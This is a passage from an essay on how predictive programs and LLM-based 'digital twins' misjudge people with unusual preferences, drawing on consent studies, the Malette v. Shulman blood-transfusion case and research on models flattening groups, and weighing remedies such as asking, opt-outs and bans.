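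A company that compared the programs by accuracy alone would choose the first one. If, as before, W is the harm from a wrongful action and M is the harm from a wrongful omission, the first program causes 100W of harm and the second causes 50W + 70M. The second is better whenever W is more than 1.4 times M.

A person can be one of the 100 without being eccentric, because she can share most of her neighbours' tastes and still refuse this particular request.

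### Where the errors come from

A predictor has less evidence about a person when its data include few people like them. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, note that one round of a major American opinion survey includes only about thirty Black Republicans. With so few answers, a statistical model designed to be cautious will shift its estimates towards the average of some larger group. This reduces its total error but makes the estimates less accurate for people who differ from that group.

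Some people who would refuse to share their data are missing from the study's data because they also refused to join it. Norval and Henderson asked the administrators of 50 medical support groups on Facebook to tell their members about the research. Fifteen replied, and nine agreed. Of the 100 people who signed up, 33 withdrew or did not finish. People who distrust researchers are the most important examples to include when building a model of who will share health data, and this kind of recruitment is likely to miss them. Recruiting more volunteers the same way would not help, and neither would testing the model on other volunteers.

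Group membership can also mislead. Suppose 90 percent of a congregation would refuse a certain treatment, but one member has privately decided to accept it. A program whose only data about her is which church she attends can't distinguish her from the others. More facts about her will help only if they are related to her decision.

People also change. If a woman converted to a new faith last year, a model trained on twenty years of her emails was trained mostly on what she wrote before she converted. The amount of old material may make its predictions look better supported than they are.

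An unusual preference may also be a deep commitment, like that of Enoch's Christian Scientist. A predictor is then most likely to be wrong about the people a mistake would hurt most.

The Canadian case *Malette v. Shulman* involved a commitment of this kind. In 1979, a car accident left Georgette Malette unconscious and badly injured. A nurse found a card in her purse stating that she was a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood under any circumstances. The doctor, David Shulman, believed she would die without a transfusion and doubted that the card reflected her current wishes, so he gave her blood. She recovered and sued him. In 1990, Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld an award of $20,000 for battery.

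Most patients in Malette's condition would have wanted the blood, and if she hadn't been carrying a card with her written refusal, Shulman could have relied on the usual rule for emergencies. The card was the only thing that distinguished her from those patients, and he gave her the blood despite it.

### Predicting only for people who match the norm

A program could avoid some of these errors by predicting only for people who turn out to be typical. Hutton and Henderson's program, mentioned earlier, does this. In *I Didn’t Sign Up for This!* (2015), they tested it with 109 people and an imaginary study of how emotions spread on Facebook.

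The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of three methods. The first group accepted a general consent form, which was treated as permission to use everything. The second group decided separately about each of up to 100 items from their own profiles. The third group, of 38 people, used the program, which compared their answers about each type of item, such as photos or location check-ins, with a norm from an earlier study. In this test, the program stopped asking about a type of item once a person's answers either matched the norm or clearly departed from it. For those who departed from it, the program relied on the person's own rate of sharing so far.

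All the participants then looked through what their method would have shared and removed anything they objected to.

| Method | Average number of questions | Shared items that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| General consent form | 0 | 91.2% |
| Stop asking once a pattern appears | 67.2 | 92.7% |
| Ask about every item | 81.9 | 99.3% |

On average, the program asked about 18 percent fewer questions than the method that asked about everything, but it was barely more accurate than the consent form. For the 27.7 percent of participants whom it matched to the norm within six questions, it asked 41.1 percent fewer questions and was more than 96.5 percent accurate. It needed at least 15 answers to detect that someone departed from the norm, and its predictions for those people were then poor. Hutton and Henderson conclude that a program should keep asking these people.

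In the matching test the article describes, the program apparently counted a p-value of 0.1 or less as a match, but in a test of whether two proportions are equal, a low p-value normally suggests that they differ. This may only be a mistake in the write-up. If it isn't, some of the "typical" participants may have been people who said yes to everything, which would also make their remaining answers easy to predict.

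The accuracy figures count only items that a method would have shared, so a program could wrongly withhold many items without lowering its score. They also apply only to the day of the test. When 71 participants returned a week later, the first week's results would have led to too much sharing in all three groups, including the group that had answered every question.

### Digital twins

In this research, a *digital twin* is a language model that uses information about a particular person to answer questions as that person would. Twins ought to help people with unusual preferences, because a twin draws on the person's own record as well as on what similar people say.

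In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in 19 new studies with 1,784 people who had each already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. GPT-4.1 predicted each person's new answers from their earlier ones.

The table reports accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 when the prediction equals the person's answer and falls as the two move apart on the answer scale. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins that gave higher answers than other twins, with 0 meaning no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

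| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record made the model only slightly better at telling people apart. The twins' answers varied less than the real answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.

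Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a model can score well while predicting little about how individuals differ. They divide each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from the average. In four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using a language model. The models' predictions accounted for between 1.8 and 10.8 percent of the variation in people's deviations.

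Some deviations are noise, since people may answer differently on another day. In one of the datasets, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Around 61 percent of the variation in their deviations was stable, and most of that was specific to a person and a question. For instance, someone might like jazz more than most people do but dislike coriander. The model recovered about a tenth of this stable, specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 percent. Someone's earlier answer to a question is therefore a much better guide to whether she has an unusual preference than a great deal of general knowledge about her.

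Ahn and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on human answers. Before this training, its answers varied 63 percent as much as people's did, and afterwards 93 percent as much. But it became worse at matching the unusual answers to the people who gave them. A developer who checked only how much the answers varied would think the training had solved the problem.

An average error can also hide large errors at the extremes. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had models read the Facebook posts of 125 people and answer a personality questionnaire as each person would. On a five-point scale, GPT-4's estimates of openness to experience were off by 0.50 points on average. The error was about 0.2 for the quarter of people who scored highest and about 1.1 for the quarter who scored lowest. Most people in the sample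 were fairly open, so GPT-4 was least accurate for the unusual ones.

The interview-based models from Stanford and Google DeepMind, described earlier, did better. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the version using only interviews scored 0.83 relative to people's own consistency. But a version using only demographic facts scored 0.74, so the interviews account for a fairly small part of that result.

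Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models and richer information improved some aspects of performance, but that twins that reproduced average results often gave little information about which individuals differed from the average.

### How models flatten groups

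Researchers also ask language models to answer as a typical member of some group. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) summarises two problems with this from earlier research. Models tend to give an outsider's view of a group instead of what its members think, and they portray those members as too similar. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found, for example, that models wrote less varied self-descriptions for Middle Eastern and Hispanic characters than for other ethnic groups.

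In *SimBench* (2025), models were worse at predicting the answers of specific groups than those of the general population. The researchers picked questions on which groups differ most, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to predict how Americans with particular pairs of traits had answered 15 rounds of a national survey. Both traits affected people's real answers, and their effects roughly added up. But in 75 to 82 percent of cases, one trait alone explained a model's errors better than the two together did, as if the other trait had no effect on the model's predictions.

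Race and religion were especially likely to have no effect on the models' predictions, although religion had the strongest influence on real opinions in most of the survey rounds. In the model studied most closely, this mainly affected minorities, such as Black, Jewish and atheist respondents. A hospital therefore can't assume that adding a patient's faith to a prompt will affect the prediction.

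In the same study, however, belonging to a rare group did not by itself make a person harder to predict. The models seemed to make larger errors about rare combinations, such as Republican atheists, but this was because the survey had so few real people to compare them with. After the researchers corrected for that, the errors were no larger than for common combinations. The simulated answers within each group were also more spread out than the real ones, so a model can make groups too similar to one another without making the members of each group too similar.

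### What the remedies cost

The table applies several rules to the 1,000 people in the opening example. It assumes that everyone answers truthfully and, for the opt-out rule, that 60 of the 100 refusers opt out. "Flagged" people are the 120 for whom the second program predicts "no".

| Rule | Questions asked | Refusers overridden | Willing people passed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on everyone | 0 | 100 | 0 |
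| Act unless someone opts out | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Hold back from flagged people | 0 | 50 | 70 |
| Ask flagged people | 120 | 50 | 0 |
| Ask everyone | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Act on nobody | 0 | 0 | 900 |

An easy opt-out is attractive because most people don't have to do anything. Those who refuse have to hear about the rule, find the form and perhaps do the same again for every hospital, employer and website that predicts their choices. Opting out can also expose a belief that someone has kept from her family or her boss. A single register for many decisions would reduce the work, but it would also be a list of people with unusual views.

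Asking only the flagged people is better than holding back from them, because the 70 willing people can say yes. It takes 120 questions and halves the number of refusers who are overridden. The other 50 refusers are still overridden because they look typical, so nobody asks them. A program that asks when its prediction is uncertain, like the one Wu and colleagues tested, has the same weakness, since it may predict with high confidence that a dissenting member of a uniform congregation agrees with the rest. People who know they are unusual could help by giving a standing instruction, such as "always ask me about medical treatment".

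This remedy also means that people with unusual preferences get asked more questions than everyone else. That is probably reasonable when a mistake would be serious. For trivial decisions, the extra questions could burden people just for being different, and some might start giving the usual answer to make the questions stop.

Developers could also report how often a predictor overrides refusers, separately from its overall accuracy. This would show that the first program overrides all 100 refusals and the second overrides half. Few researchers report anything close to this now. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that used language models in place of people, and only six compared the predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions. None of the six checked whether predicting the average answer for everyone would have worked as well. *Personas Are Not People* (2026)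 cites a review of 63 studies with simulated people, of which only 35 percent reported anything about how representative those simulated people were.

Reporting a program's errors on refusers separately takes little extra work, but the test must include enough refusers for the result to be informative. If it includes only ten and the program correctly predicts five of their refusals, its true success rate for refusers could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent. Reporting errors by religion or ethnicity would require collecting that information, which some people would rather not give. Any such report would also leave out refusers who never joined the test.

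The strictest remedy is to ban relying on prediction for certain acts. If people can answer, a ban only adds the time it takes to ask them, and for sex or a planned operation that delay is tiny compared with the harm of a mistake. If they can't answer, a ban on acting would protect the 100 people who would refuse, but the 900 who were willing would go without. In an emergency, some of those 900 would die. A ban therefore makes most sense when a mistake would be serious and the person can still speak for herself.

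### Whether other methods treat them better

Defenders of prediction can reply that the alternatives also fail people with unusual preferences. A fixed rule, such as always giving blood, is equivalent to the first program and overrides everyone who would refuse but can't say so. Relatives may wrongly assume that a patient still holds the faith she grew up in. In the stroke treatment study described earlier, relatives identified only one of the five patients who would have refused.

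Earp and colleagues add that people may not be candid even when asked. When planning their future care, patients may feel pressure to stress religious or family values and play down others, such as personal freedom. That pressure is presumably greatest for patients whose real views would upset the people present. Earp and colleagues also cite a review that found no evidence that such planning made patients more likely to receive care that matched their goals.

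This reply is right that critics should compare predictors with real families and paperwork, not with a perfect conversation, but it doesn't follow that the methods are equally bad. Relatives make different mistakes in different families, and a dissenter may have one friend who knows what she really thinks. If many hospitals use the same predictor, it will probably make the same mistake about her in all of them. But engineers can find and correct a repeated mistake more easily than anyone can correct the different mistakes of thousands of families.

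Asking a conscious patient lets her correct a wrong assumption in one sentence, an advantage that neither relatives nor predictors can match. Asking can't help someone who arrives unconscious, with no card, no friends and no written record of her beliefs. Every available method will probably lead to her getting the treatment most people would want.
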